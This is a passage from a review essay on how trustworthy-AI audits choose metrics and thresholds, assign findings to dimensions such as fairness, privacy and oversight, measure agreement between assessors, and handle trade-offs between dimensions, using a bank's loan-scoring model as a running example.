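The last choice is easy to overlook. The bank doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid, so they are missing from the test. If it used to turn away many reliable young applicants, the measured gap could be misleading.

This freedom lets an assessor fit the criterion to the use, but a developer could also pick a lenient criterion and write a plausible justification for it. Two assessors could reach opposite findings on the same system without either making a mistake. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, also reject a single set of thresholds for all uses, but they want regulators in each sector to help develop metrics and acceptable levels for particular uses. They describe some existing candidates for lending. Singh and colleagues proposed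 a fairness metric for loan approvals, with levels they considered acceptable, and Lee and Floridi found the standard metrics unsuitable for mortgage lending and developed their own.

### Graded answers in the VCIO method

VDE SPEC 90012, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), leaves the assessor less to design. It was written for the German electrical engineering association VDE with experts from industry and universities. VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. The values are the specification's dimensions: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Most indicators are questions, and the observables are the possible answers, graded from A (best) to G.

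One branch starts at the value of fairness and leads to the criterion "Assuring fairness during development". The fifth of its seven indicators asks whether "metrics to track/evaluate fairness" are in place for the groups and the fairness definition that the developer has chosen. The assessor picks from these observables:

| Grade | Observable for this indicator |
|---|---|
| G | "No" |
| F | No description |
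| E | "A metric to measure and track fairness is in place" |
| D | "Several metrics to measure and track fairness are in place" |
| C | Several metrics, which fully match the fairness definition throughout the system's life |
| B | As for C, and the developer worked out the metrics together with the target group and marginalised users |
| A | As for B, and the metrics are well documented and open to the public |

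A software company that tracked both the gap in wrongful refusals and the ratio of approval rates would earn at least a D. It could earn a C by linking both metrics to its definition of fairness, from development to use. It would have to involve the people concerned, including young borrowers, in working out the metrics to earn a B.

These grades depend on how well the company measures fairness, whatever it finds. A loan system could get an A with a gap of eight points or thirty. The other six indicators under this criterion cover matters such as whether the company identified marginalised groups, analysed its data for bias and weighed trade-offs, but none measures how large the remaining disparity is.

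The specification does set numerical thresholds elsewhere. One of the environmental questions it places under fairness grades the share of renewable energy in the data centres used for development, requiring, for example, at least 80 per cent for a C and at least 40 per cent for an E. A threshold for renewable energy is easier to standardise than one for a gap between groups of borrowers, because the same percentage means much the same thing for any AI system.

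Hauschke and Hildebrandt acknowledge that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. People have to make new value judgments at each level, and the same indicator can serve several criteria. For example, the idea of fairness doesn't determine whether publishing the metrics deserves a better grade than consulting the people affected. The specification differs from the Fraunhofer procedure mainly in who makes these judgments and when. The specification fixes most of them once, for all systems, which makes results easier to compare but less closely fitted to a particular use.

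The specification also describes a system regardless of how risky its use is, and it sets no minimum grade, though buyers, companies or regulators can add one. The MISSION KI standard combines graded answers with a rating of protection needs similar to Fraunhofer's. It comes with a digital testing portal, according to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025).

According to the OECD entry, an organisation first uses that rating to determine which dimensions and criteria matter for its system and how demanding the target should be. For a system that optimises power distribution, non-discrimination hardly matters, but operators and authorities need to understand its decisions. The organisation then answers the remaining questions on a shorter scale, from A to D. Three of the 15 criteria cover non-discrimination: avoiding unjustified distortions, accessibility, and stakeholder participation. The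 standard links its grades to specific analyses and measures and, in some cases, to an explicit decision to accept the residual risk.

### Risks and mechanisms in the Eticas taxonomy

Galdon Clavell and colleagues try to avoid the mixture of harms, mechanisms and causes that they found in the MIT database. In their taxonomy, a risk is an abstract harm, and a mechanism is a concrete way in which that harm appears. They compare this to medicine, which separates a disease from its signs and treatments.

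One of the risks they publish in full is that members of protected groups systematically get worse outcomes. It has four mechanisms:

- people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once fare especially badly
- the design shuts out people with disabilities
- the system works less well for some groups
- some groups get a smaller share of opportunities, such as jobs or credit

In the loan system, the harm is that young people who would have repaid don't get loans. The mechanisms are less accurate scores and the way the bank allocates credit. One cause is the shortage of young borrowers in the training data. The distinction is useful because the auditor measures the harm, tests the mechanisms, and recommends a remedy for the cause.

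Thresholds can also differ between mechanisms. Galdon Clavell and colleagues show this with two ways a language model can leak personal information. In disclosure, the model reveals personal data that someone entered during use. In memorisation, it repeats personal data from its training. For disclosure, they took published results for a March 2023 version of GPT-4 from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark. The metric was the share of trials in which the model gave away an email address from its context. The rate was 0 per cent with no example of such a disclosure in the prompt, 51 per cent after one example and 84 per cent after three.

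Galdon Clavell and colleagues place disclosure in their most severe band when its rate reaches 60 per cent, and memorisation when its rate reaches 30 per cent. They are stricter about memorisation because the person whose data the model repeats does not know about the exposure, whereas someone who types in personal data has at least some awareness of it. These thresholds are a first attempt that they expect to refine, and another auditor could reasonably choose others. They also list a third mechanism, in which one customer's data reaches another customer. They had no test for it yet, so its entry in the record is empty. An auditor can therefore see that nobody has checked it, which would not be visible from a single "privacy" score.

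Eticas splits and merges risks by a rule that should leave each one with a single test protocol. The three groups of risks under bias and fairness follow the same logic. Unequal outcomes need statistics on different groups, demeaning portrayals need content analysis, and bias that grows over time needs long-term monitoring. The rule keeps audits manageable, and a typical audit covers about 10 to 30 of the 70 risks.

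But the rule depends on what counts as one protocol. Disclosure and memorisation belong to a single risk, although they need different prompts, data and thresholds. Testing whether a blind applicant can complete the bank's form is very different from comparing approval rates, yet both fall under the risk of worse outcomes for protected groups. Applied strictly, the rule would seem to split both risks. Eticas keeps most of its mechanisms and tests private, so outsiders cannot check how consistently it applies the rule.

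### Which dimensions have established metrics

All three procedures are easier to apply where researchers have already developed good measures. McCormack and Bendechache reviewed 63 publications to find out how far researchers had done this for the EU expert group's seven requirements. They used "metric" to mean a quantity that an assessor can typically calculate from interactions with the AI system.

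| EU requirement | Metrics found | Examples and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Many | Differences between groups; how a decision changes for an otherwise identical person. None for accessibility or stakeholder participation |
| Technical robustness and safety | Several | Success rate of simulated attacks; performance under changed conditions |
| Privacy and data governance | A handful | Amount of training data that leaks from a model |
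| Transparency | A handful | Diversity of data sources; otherwise mostly scored checklists |
| Human agency and oversight | None | Questions about whether people can step in or stop the system |
| Accountability | None | Checks of documents and of risk management |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Discussion of jobs, culture and energy use |

Even for fairness, the most developed area, the review found that researchers often used a metric to show that their own technique worked, without explaining why they had chosen it or considering alternatives. The AI Act makes this a practical problem by requiring providers of certain high-risk systems to document why their performance metrics are appropriate.

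The pattern is plausible, but the review is weaker evidence for the empty categories than for the full ones. Its main search used terms such as "bias", "fairness", "explainability" and "transparency", but not "privacy", "robustness", "oversight" or "energy". Although the reviewers added some papers by following citations, they were more likely to find work on fairness than on electricity use. They mention that the AI Act measures scale by the number of computing operations in training, and suggest using the same count to assess a mortgage system's use of resources. VDE SPEC 90012 had already included percentages for renewable energy.

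For accountability, the definition of a metric is part of the explanation. An auditor can't learn who at the bank has the authority to reverse a refusal by sending applications to the loan model, and has to read documents and talk to people instead. McCormack and Bendechache consider manual assessment inadequate for the complexity and unknown risks of AI, and want metrics that assessors can calculate and monitor easily. This aim is reasonable for accuracy or data leaks but suits accountability much less well. Human oversight is in between. For instance, an auditor could measure how often loan officers overrule wrong scores, but would have to observe the officers as well as the model.

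To assess transparency, researchers often measure an explanation by asking users how much they trust the system. McCormack and Bendechache report that better explanations and higher trust tend to go together, but trust also depends on the user, the organisation and the social setting. A refused applicant might trust a clear and friendly explanation even if it gave the wrong reason.

### What work from 2025 and 2026 has added

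Recent work has mostly turned existing knowledge into checks an assessor can carry out. *Towards the Assessment of Trustworthy AI* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, December 2025) catalogues 21 controls and links them to reliability, transparency, fairness, robustness and privacy. Eight controls apply to data collection, five to training and eight to evaluation. Most of the data collection controls serve several of these properties.

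Anisetti and colleagues give the example of a system that outlines tumours on MRI scans. It passes the control on data diversity if the scans come from at least three manufacturers' machines and cover three specified types of image. This criterion is concrete enough that any two assessors with the records should agree on the result. But Anisetti and colleagues do not explain why three manufacturers are enough, so the threshold itself still depends on judgment. They also describe the scheme as preliminary.

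Eticas has gone further in testing, but over a narrow range. Galdon Clavell and colleagues have defined assessments for five dimensions (fairness, privacy, reliability, security and governance), but have run the full process only for selected privacy and fairness risks, using public benchmark data. MISSION KI covers human oversight, with one criterion for people's capacity to act and another for supervision, but its assessors grade answers and evidence there too. None of this work provides established measures for the largest gaps found in the 2024 review.

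The most detailed recent work on a single dimension is *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, October 2026), which examines what any framework for robustness audits should contain. According to the researchers, a testable claim about robustness specifies the system or part under examination, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions, and the acceptable result. For the loan system, one such claim might be that changing an applicant's stated income by up to 2 per cent alters fewer than one decision in 200. Evidence for that claim would not show how the system handles misspelt job titles, which would need a separate test.

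Owotogbe and colleagues began with 2,890 records from academic databases and Google Scholar. Two researchers screened them, and 74 studies met the criteria for relevance and quality. The team drew 43 requirements from these studies and sorted them into 16 categories. Some concern people, such as the auditor's independence. Others concern the work of auditing, such as stress-testing a model, or qualities of the audit process, such as its cost.

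The team then invited 1,720 people, found through GitHub and LinkedIn, to rate the requirements. They received 143 responses and kept 128, from researchers and practitioners with experience in AI or related work. Each of the 128 rated all 43 requirements on a five-point scale. Of the resulting 5,504 ratings, 81.2 per cent expressed agreement or strong agreement. The team classed 41 requirements as strongly supported, meaning that the median rating was at least 4 and at least 75 per cent of respondents agreed. The other two had somewhat less support.

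Respondents also wrote 586 usable comments, two of which led the team to add a 44th requirement, on external components. This requirement says that an auditor should identify the outside models, data and services that a system depends on, and state how limited access to them restricts the audit's conclusion. If the bank's system used data from a credit agency, for example, the auditor would have to consider what happens when the agency changes its records or its service fails. Respondents did not rate this requirement because the team added it after the survey.

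The high agreement shows that the list looks sensible to people in the field, but it is easy to agree that an auditor should check data for errors or report an audit's limits. Respondents rated each item separately, so they didn't have to say which they would drop if time or money ran short. Only about 8 per cent of those invited replied, and they may have been unusually interested in robustness.

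Two of the requirements affect how auditors choose thresholds. One is to use standard metrics where they exist, so that people can compare results across systems. The other is to use tests and thresholds that fit the risks of each field. Auditors can meet both by using the same metrics but setting different limits. For example, a lender and a hospital could both report how often a small change in the input alters a decision, with a stricter limit for the hospital. Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet tried their 44 requirements in real audits, so it is unclear how many a small auditing team could satisfy.

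## How criteria are assigned to dimensions, and where the categories overlap

Once a criterion has a metric and a limit, the assessor has to decide which heading of the report it goes under. For the loan system's gap in wrongful refusals, the choice between fairness and reliability affects which specialist checks it and which summary the bank's board reads. Most criteria clearly fit one heading, but some fit two or more. The reason for the overlap matters because a remedy for one kind may not help with another.

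### How dimensions come to share a criterion

Sometimes a single measurement is evidence for two dimensions. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a list of properties for military AI systems, contains a clear case. The group measures resilience by the mean time to recovery (MTTR), which is how long a system takes on average to work again after a failure. It measures availability with a formula that contains the same quantity, together with the mean time to failure (MTTF):

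availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

Suppose the bank's scoring service runs for 90 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to recover, so its availability is 90 per cent. If engineers cut the recovery time to 5 hours, availability rises to about 95 per cent and the resilience figure improves by half. The group puts resilience among general software properties and availability under security, so an auditor could report this one improvement under both headings. This is harmless if readers know that both figures come from the same log.

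In the same list, the TAID Working Group also counts work on detecting and reducing bias towards a system's transparency score, although bias has its own entry. This link is harder to defend, because a company could improve its transparency score by removing a bias from its model without disclosing anything.

Dimensions also overlap when one is a means to another. Kowald and colleagues describe human oversight as observing and interpreting what an AI system does, and interfering in it. A loan officer can hardly interpret a score without knowing what went into it, so oversight depends partly on transparency towards the officer. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that describes how operators who cannot understand a system cannot step in while it is failing.

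Oversight depends only partly on transparency, though. An officer who gets excellent explanations but has no authority to overrule a score can't provide oversight. Even without an explanation, an officer may still catch an absurd score, such as the lowest one for an applicant with a steady income and no debts. A good result on transparency therefore can't replace a result on oversight. An auditor could test oversight directly by planting wrong scores and counting how many the officers correct, then check whether poor explanations caused the misses. The defence list makes a similar substitution for "responsibility". It gives no separate metric and refers the reader to transparency, even though a company can document a decision process thoroughly and still have nobody who answers for the result.

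Change after deployment affects nearly every dimension at once. Suppose the bank launches a phone app and many more young people start applying. The model may make more mistakes (reliability), the gap between age groups may widen (fairness), explanations written for branch customers may no longer make sense (transparency), and the app gives attackers a new way in (security). A framework can give such a broad concern its own heading, repeat it under every heading, or treat it as a background condition. Kowald and colleagues choose the last option for safety, reproducibility, sustainability, societal and environmental well-being, and data governance, which they regard as underpinning their six requirements. This keeps the list short, but it may leave no one assigned to check a concern that lacks its own heading.

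Finally, two things can look related because they share a name. The TAID Working Group's definition of controllability first describes a property that lets a human or another external agent intervene in a system's functioning, then the ability to manipulate inputs and conditions during testing. These are separate abilities. For example, an auditor may be able to feed the loan model any invented application while the bank's officers can't overrule a single score. The testing sense belongs with "testability", which has its own entry and covers much the same thing.

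The Fraunhofer catalogue also uses a few terms broadly. Its dimension "autonomy and control" covers the autonomy of both the AI application and people, and more of one may mean less of the other. Poretschkin and colleagues stretch the word "availability" to cover a chatbot that learns from its users and, after receiving masses of swear words, replies mostly with swear words. The chatbot still replies promptly. They count it as partly unavailable because it no longer provides its original function, a problem that a security specialist would miss by checking only whether the server was responding.

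### Where the Fraunhofer catalogue draws its boundaries

The catalogue separates the AI component (reliability) from the software around it (safety and security), so the boundary between the two dimensions depends mainly on where the developer acts. For example, Poretschkin and colleagues assign adversarial examples to reliability because a weakness in the model causes them, so training the model on manipulated inputs and testing it against them go there. Encrypting the model's parameters and limiting how many queries a user can send also help, because attacks tend to succeed more often when the attacker knows more about the model, but these measures go under safety and security.

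Their example is a face recognition system that someone fools by holding up a photograph. Training the AI application to detect movements such as blinking is a reliability measure, while adding an infrared camera is a safety and security measure. In the loan system, an applicant might discover that an oddly spelled job title raises the score. Retraining the model to ignore the spelling would fall under reliability, and replacing the free-text field with a fixed list of jobs would fall under safety and security.

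Some failures must be assessed under both reliability and safety and security. For example, a voice assistant may receive speech in a language it was not built for and mistake a remark for an order to buy something. Ordinary software usually can't detect this error, so the catalogue puts detection by the model under reliability. The response, such as handing control to the user or shutting down, falls under functional safety, a risk area within safety and security. Because detection and response must fit together, the catalogue makes an exception to its scoping rule. The assessor must examine functional safety if the reliability measures depend on it, even when a low protection requirement excludes the rest of safety and security from the audit.

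Overlapping protection can be useful as a backup, but less so if both layers fail in the same circumstances. Where detection in the model and safety measures outside it complement each other, Poretschkin and colleagues ask for documentation that the tests correlate only weakly, so that the risk of a simultaneous failure is manageable. For instance, a bank could check for unusual applications both in the model and in the surrounding software, but if both checks looked only for implausible incomes, both would miss a misspelled job title.

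IT security traditionally aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. The TAID Working Group keeps all three under security, but Poretschkin and colleagues keep only integrity and availability there and put the disclosure of information under data protection. In their scheme, a finding that an outsider read past borrowers' records goes under data protection, and a finding that the outsider altered them goes under safety and security.

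Encryption would fit under both data protection and safety and security, so it is listed under safety and security to avoid describing the same measures twice. The data protection dimension focuses on confidentiality measures in the design of the learning algorithm. A leak can also affect security, because stolen training data or model parameters may help someone manipulate the system. The assessor has to consider that possibility in the security risk analysis.

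These boundaries are based on several principles: the cause of a fault, the place where a developer can fix it, the kind of damage and, for encryption, convenience. For example, a system that stops responding falls under functional safety if it causes physical damage, and under integrity and availability if it causes other damage. Nobody could work out all these rules from the names of the six dimensions, but they are written in the catalogue, so assessors who have read it should have fewer reasons to classify the same fault differently.

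Poretschkin and colleagues address change after deployment by repeating a risk area called "control of dynamics" in every dimension except autonomy and control. It covers concept drift, where the world changes around the system, as when the bank's new app attracts different applicants, and model drift, where the model keeps learning and changes for the worse.

The five versions cover different consequences of change. The transparency version covers changes in the requirements for explanations or in the methods that produce them. The data protection version includes the danger that new background information lets someone link supposedly anonymous records to a person. To limit repetition, Poretschkin and colleagues mostly leave continued learning out of the security version, since the reliability version covers it, and include only safety mechanisms that depend on the system's performance.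 Having separate versions makes a specialist in one dimension less likely to overlook change, but a developer could still end up running five monitoring processes for one model.

A developer who uses one measure against several risks can reduce paperwork by documenting it once and referring to that document elsewhere. The bank's log of queries and scores, for example, might appear in full under transparency, with references to it under reliability and security. The assessor still has to judge the log against each risk area's criteria, because a log that is good enough for investigating a break-in may be useless for explaining a refusal.

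### Measuring the overlap on a fifteen-question list

It is usually hard to tell how much overlap a framework contains, because few frameworks record every dimension that each item serves. *An Abbreviated Assessment List to Support the Responsible Development and Use* (Dignum, Nieves and colleagues, 2021), from Umeå University in Sweden, is an exception. It reduces the EU expert group's self-assessment list to 15 questions for a quick scan of AI applications, and identifies the questions that belong to each of the group's seven requirements.

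| Requirement | Questions | Questions it shares |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 1, 5, 8, 9 | 1, 5, 8, 9 |
| Technical robustness and safety | 7, 8, 10 | 8 |
| Privacy and data governance | 2, 6, 11 | None |
| Transparency | 3, 12, 13, 14 | 13, 14 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 1, 4 | 1 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 5, 9, 14 | 5, 9, 14 |
| Accountability | 13, 15 | 13 |

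The 15 questions produce 21 assignments because six of them are each assigned to two requirements. Every question on human agency or societal well-being also belongs to another requirement. Human agency shares each of its four questions with fairness, robustness or societal well-being, so anyone who reported results by requirement could never find a weakness in human agency alone. For example, Question 9 asks whether people can still get a public service without using the AI system. An organisation that answers "no" looks worse on both human agency and societal well-being.

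The Jaccard index puts a number on how much two sets overlap. It is the number of items that both sets contain, divided by the number of items that at least one of them contains:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Human agency has questions 1, 5, 8 and 9, and societal well-being has 5, 9 and 14. They share two questions (5 and 9) out of five different ones (1, 5, 8, 9 and 14), so the index is 2/5, or 0.4.

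That is the highest value on the list. Of the 21 possible pairs among the seven requirements, only four others overlap at all. Each of these shares one question and has an index of 0.2 or slightly less. Privacy does not overlap with any other requirement.

With sets this small, a single assignment can change the index substantially. Dignum and colleagues assign question 5, on whether users get help and tutorials, to societal well-being without explaining why. Removing that assignment would halve the index for the pair to 0.2.

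Some questions could arguably count towards additional dimensions. Question 15, on whether users can contest a decision or demand human intervention, counts only towards accountability, but it also concerns human agency. Question 10, on open-source code, counts only towards robustness, although most people would probably think of transparency first. Question 7 covers security features that prevent the disclosure of data, among other things, but does not count towards privacy. If these three questions also counted towards human agency, transparency and privacy respectively, nine of the 15 questions would count twice, and privacy would no longer be free of overlap. The index for human agency and societal well-being would fall from 0.4 to 0.33, because human agency would have five questions instead of four. The index depends on how one team assigned its questions, so another team could get different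 figures from the same list.

### Do assessors choose the same category?

There is little direct evidence on whether other teams would categorize issues differently. One possible source is Z-Inspection, a method for assessing AI systems in which a group of experts maps issues to ethical principles. According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), an interdisciplinary team first examines the claims about a system and the evidence for them, then does the mapping, drawing on the EU expert group's framework among other sources. *Auditing of AI* (2024), which introduces a journal's collection of papers on the subject, mentions applications of the method in healthcare and environmental monitoring. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a more recent case, a system that predicts type 2 diabetes from genetic risk scores. The assessors alternated between discussions within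 their own disciplines and across them to work out which issues mattered most.

Cases like these show that experts from different fields can carry out such an assessment together. They are much weaker evidence that the experts would have chosen the same headings separately, because the method centers on discussion, in which people influence one another. To find out, someone would have to collect each expert's mapping before the discussion and compare them.

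Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) describe eleven training sessions in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, which they ran between April and October 2026 for about 430 people. Roughly two thirds were students, and the rest included research ethics reviewers, engineers and policymakers. In most sessions, participants read about a realistic but invented system, looked for ethical problems and assigned them to the expert group's seven requirements. In an exercise about an AI companion for families with children, participants often classified the problems differently, with some putting privacy first and others human autonomy, well-being, safety or transparency. An issue could also move between requirements during discussion, such as from privacy to well-being or from non-discrimination to oversight.

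Prégent and Grinbaum also noticed differences between professions. Lawyers quickly turned to privacy and non-discrimination, many engineers began with robustness and safety, and policymakers and people from civil society often started with non-discrimination and well-being. This might mean that lawyers and engineers classify the same problem differently, but it could equally mean that they notice different problems. If they notice different problems, that would be a reason to have mixed audit teams, but it would not be evidence about the categories. Prégent and Grinbaum made these observations informally and did not count how often people disagreed.

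Studies that count how often auditors agree usually correct for chance. If two auditors sort 100 findings under two headings, and each uses each heading half the time, they will agree on about 50 by chance. Suppose they agree on 80. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance: (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha has a similar scale and also works with more than two people.

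The largest relevant study, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers incidents rather than audits. The team collected 1,331 publicly reported cases in which AI harmed a child or might plausibly have done so. Two members coded the cases independently, and the team checked their agreement on a random sample of 150 before resolving differences. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode, meaning how the system or the people around it went wrong. By Krippendorff's convention, values above 0.80 support firm conclusions, and values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones.

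The coders disagreed most over categories with similar definitions, such as improper use and malicious use, or breaches of social norms and breaches of governance rules. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat their findings on failure modes as provisional. Both coders belonged to the research team, so assessors new to the categories might well agree less.

Smaller studies are consistent with this but add little evidence. For *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a taxonomy of AI security incidents, three of the authors labelled five incidents and reached agreement scores between 0.65 and 0.78. That is a very small sample, and the labellers had helped to write the labels. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that the developers of one harm taxonomy for that database tried to reduce variation between annotators, but it remained one of their main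 difficulties.

People may find it easier to score something within a category someone else has chosen. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), 16 volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored evaluation reports under seven fixed categories. Alpha was 0.75 for reports that accompanied a model's release and 0.83 for later ones, and pairs of volunteers gave identical scores in 85 per cent of 390 comparisons. This is only weak support for the idea, because the lower figure is barely above the 0.73 for harm categories in the child-safety study, and the material was different.

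Assessors can agree on a problem's category and still disagree about how serious it is. *Farsight* (2024), which presents a tool that prompts developers to think about possible harms, reports a study in which seven people rated 895 harms, with three raters for each. The average kappa was 0.14 for how likely a harm was and 0.09 for how severe it would be, both close to chance. Those raters were judging short descriptions of imagined harms, and an assessor examining a real system at a real bank would have more to go on. Even so, the result raises doubts about any framework that starts with an estimate of how much damage a failure could do.

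*HarmPot* (2024) suggests that merging overlapping categories may help annotators agree. Three annotators judged how much offline harm a social media post might cause, and their agreement was only 0.25 in the first round. *HarmPot* then merged overlapping categories, for example combining race, ethnicity and nationality into "descent", and agreement rose to 0.53. But it also added new categories and rewrote the guidelines, so the experiment can't show how much the merging contributed. The figure also measures agreement on the amount of harm rather than the choice of category.

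### One category or several

If competent people classify the same problem differently, a framework can require one category or allow several. Requiring one category has practical advantages. Jiao and colleagues give each incident one primary failure mode, so their counts add up to 1,331 and readers can compare the shares directly. In an audit, a single category makes it clear who should follow up a finding. Galdon Clavell and colleagues' rule for merging risks also keeps the same test from appearing twice in an audit plan.

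Reporting only an incident's primary code loses information, as a case from the child-safety study shows. In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded the primary failure as one of robustness and reliability. They mention that no human had to confirm the alarm before the armed response, but they don't count this. Yet they consider the model's error ordinary and attribute the incident's severity to the procedure around it. A school board that saw only the primary codes might buy a more accurate detector and leave the procedure unchanged.

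If contributing failures are important enough to change the remedy, they should be in the data along with the primary code. Defenders of single categories can reply that a framework with a primary code can still record other failures, and Jiao and colleagues describe contributing failures in the cases they discuss at length. But adding those failures to the data would give the framework several labels, with one ranked first.

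Prégent and Grinbaum allow a measure to have several labels from the start. In their view, the relationship between a measure and a requirement depends on the system, the people it affects and the organisation using it. In their example of a self-driving taxi, decisions about routes and about when a remote operator steps in affect oversight, safety, transparency and accountability together. A trainee who had to choose one heading might overlook a measure that would help with all four.

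This approach can give each item several labels, which makes totals easy to misread. Popchanovska and colleagues classified the responses to AI incidents described in 6,893 database entries and assigned almost 24,000 labels, or about three and a half per entry. They had added four categories to an existing taxonomy, including one for legal action and one for avoidance and denial. Depending on the database, the subcategories in these four groups correctly account for both 37 to 42 per cent of the labels and 77 to 81 per cent of the entries, because an entry can have several labels. An auditor who wrote that "a third of the findings concern fairness" could similarly leave readers unsure whether this meant a third of the labels or a third of the findings. If the labels feed into a grade, the grade can also count one defect twice.

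Much of the disagreement goes away if auditors keep each finding separate from its labels. Galdon Clavell and colleagues write each finding once and use that record to produce the public summary, the client's report and the submission to a regulator. The bank's auditor could likewise give the problem with young borrowers one number, list it under fairness and refer to it under reliability. Anyone totalling the findings would then count each number once, regardless of how many labels it had.

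When one dimension is a means to another, two linked records are better than one record with two labels. Poor explanations and officers who never correct a wrong score are separate faults, since the bank could fix the explanations without changing what the officers do. Separate records let the auditor note that one fault may contribute to the other and check later whether it did.

None of this settles which heading should come first when assessors honestly disagree. The *HarmPot* researchers discussed their remaining disagreements as a group and decided to publish each annotator's labels separately rather than push for more agreement. An audit team could similarly record both proposed headings and the reason for each, at least for findings where the choice would change who has to act.

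## How results on one dimension affect results on another

A change that improves a system on one dimension can worsen it on another, even when the two are defined and tested separately. Suppose the bank retrains its loan model so that nobody can extract past borrowers' details from it. The privacy criteria don't mention young applicants, but the retrained model may misjudge more of them. Owotogbe and colleagues list accuracy, explainability, fairness and privacy among the properties that may suffer when developers make a system more robust.

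Results on two dimensions can be linked for reasons other than overlapping definitions. Some of these links follow from arithmetic. Researchers find others by testing many models, or by changing one model and testing it again.

### A conflict between fairness and accuracy

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In group A, 60 would repay, and in group B, 30 would. Suppose the bank knows exactly who they are. If it approves only those 90 people, it makes no mistakes, but it approves 60 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B. That violates *statistical parity*, a definition of fairness that requires the bank to approve the same share of each group.

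To satisfy statistical parity, the bank has to choose a single approval rate:

| Approval rate | Group A: refused but would repay | Group B: approved but would not repay | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 0 | 30 | 85% |
| 45% | 15 | 15 | 30 | 85% |
| 60% | 0 | 30 | 30 | 85% |

At any rate of s per cent between 30 and 60, the number of errors is

(60 − s) + (s − 30) = 30

If the bank approves fewer than 30 per cent of each group, it refuses good borrowers in both, and if it approves more than 60 per cent, it lends to people in both who won't repay. Either way, it makes more errors than it would at a rate in between. No model can therefore be right more than 85 per cent of the time while approving both groups at the same rate.

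The choice of rate still matters because it determines whom the errors affect. At 30 per cent, half of the creditworthy people in group A don't get a loan. At 60 per cent, 30 people in group B get loans they can't repay, which may hurt them as well as the bank.

The size of the conflict depends on the definition of fairness. Equal opportunity compares rates of wrongful refusal, so it creates no conflict for the bank that makes no mistakes, since its rate is zero in both groups. The 80 per cent rule creates a smaller conflict than statistical parity. The bank could meet it by approving 60 people in group A and 48 in group B, with 18 errors and 91 per cent accuracy. These accuracy figures assume a perfect predictor, so they are upper limits. A real model that is right 75 per cent of the time might reach statistical parity without losing accuracy.

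### What a correlation across models can show

Most links between dimensions are harder to calculate, so researchers run the same tests on many models and correlate the results. Many use the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models identically, −1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

When scores on two dimensions are highly correlated, an auditor can roughly estimate one from the other for models similar to those in the study. The correlation doesn't show that improving one score would improve the other, because something else may have raised both.

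In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether general capability predicts results on safety benchmarks. They combined 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated that score with the models' safety results. A positive figure in the table means that more capable models tended to do better on safety.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
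|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. A developer could train a bigger model, get better results on ETHICS and TruthfulQA, and present this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". Truthfulness still matters, but a high TruthfulQA score is weak evidence of anything beyond a model's general ability.

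The choice of metric can also make a dimension look redundant. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. Ren and colleagues measured calibration across language models in two ways. The Brier score, which penalises both poor calibration and uninformative predictions, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20. An auditor who looked only at Brier scores would probably conclude that measuring calibration adds nothing to measuring accuracy.

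Two measures can also correlate because researchers calculate them from the same material. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) scored seven models on six dimensions of reasoning, using four datasets. The dimensions derived from the models' final answers correlated fairly strongly, while those derived from the written reasoning were more distinct. The study is small, but a larger one would have the same problem.

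### Correlations among newer models

General capability explains much of the difference between models, though results on safety are much less uniform. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single underlying factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten capability benchmarks.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and kept the 48 that gave usable rankings. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, such as bias, refusal of harmful requests, or reasoning. Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated only weakly with each other, and some correlations were close to zero or negative. Reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with other reasoning benchmarks. The main patterns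 held for models from before and after October 2024.

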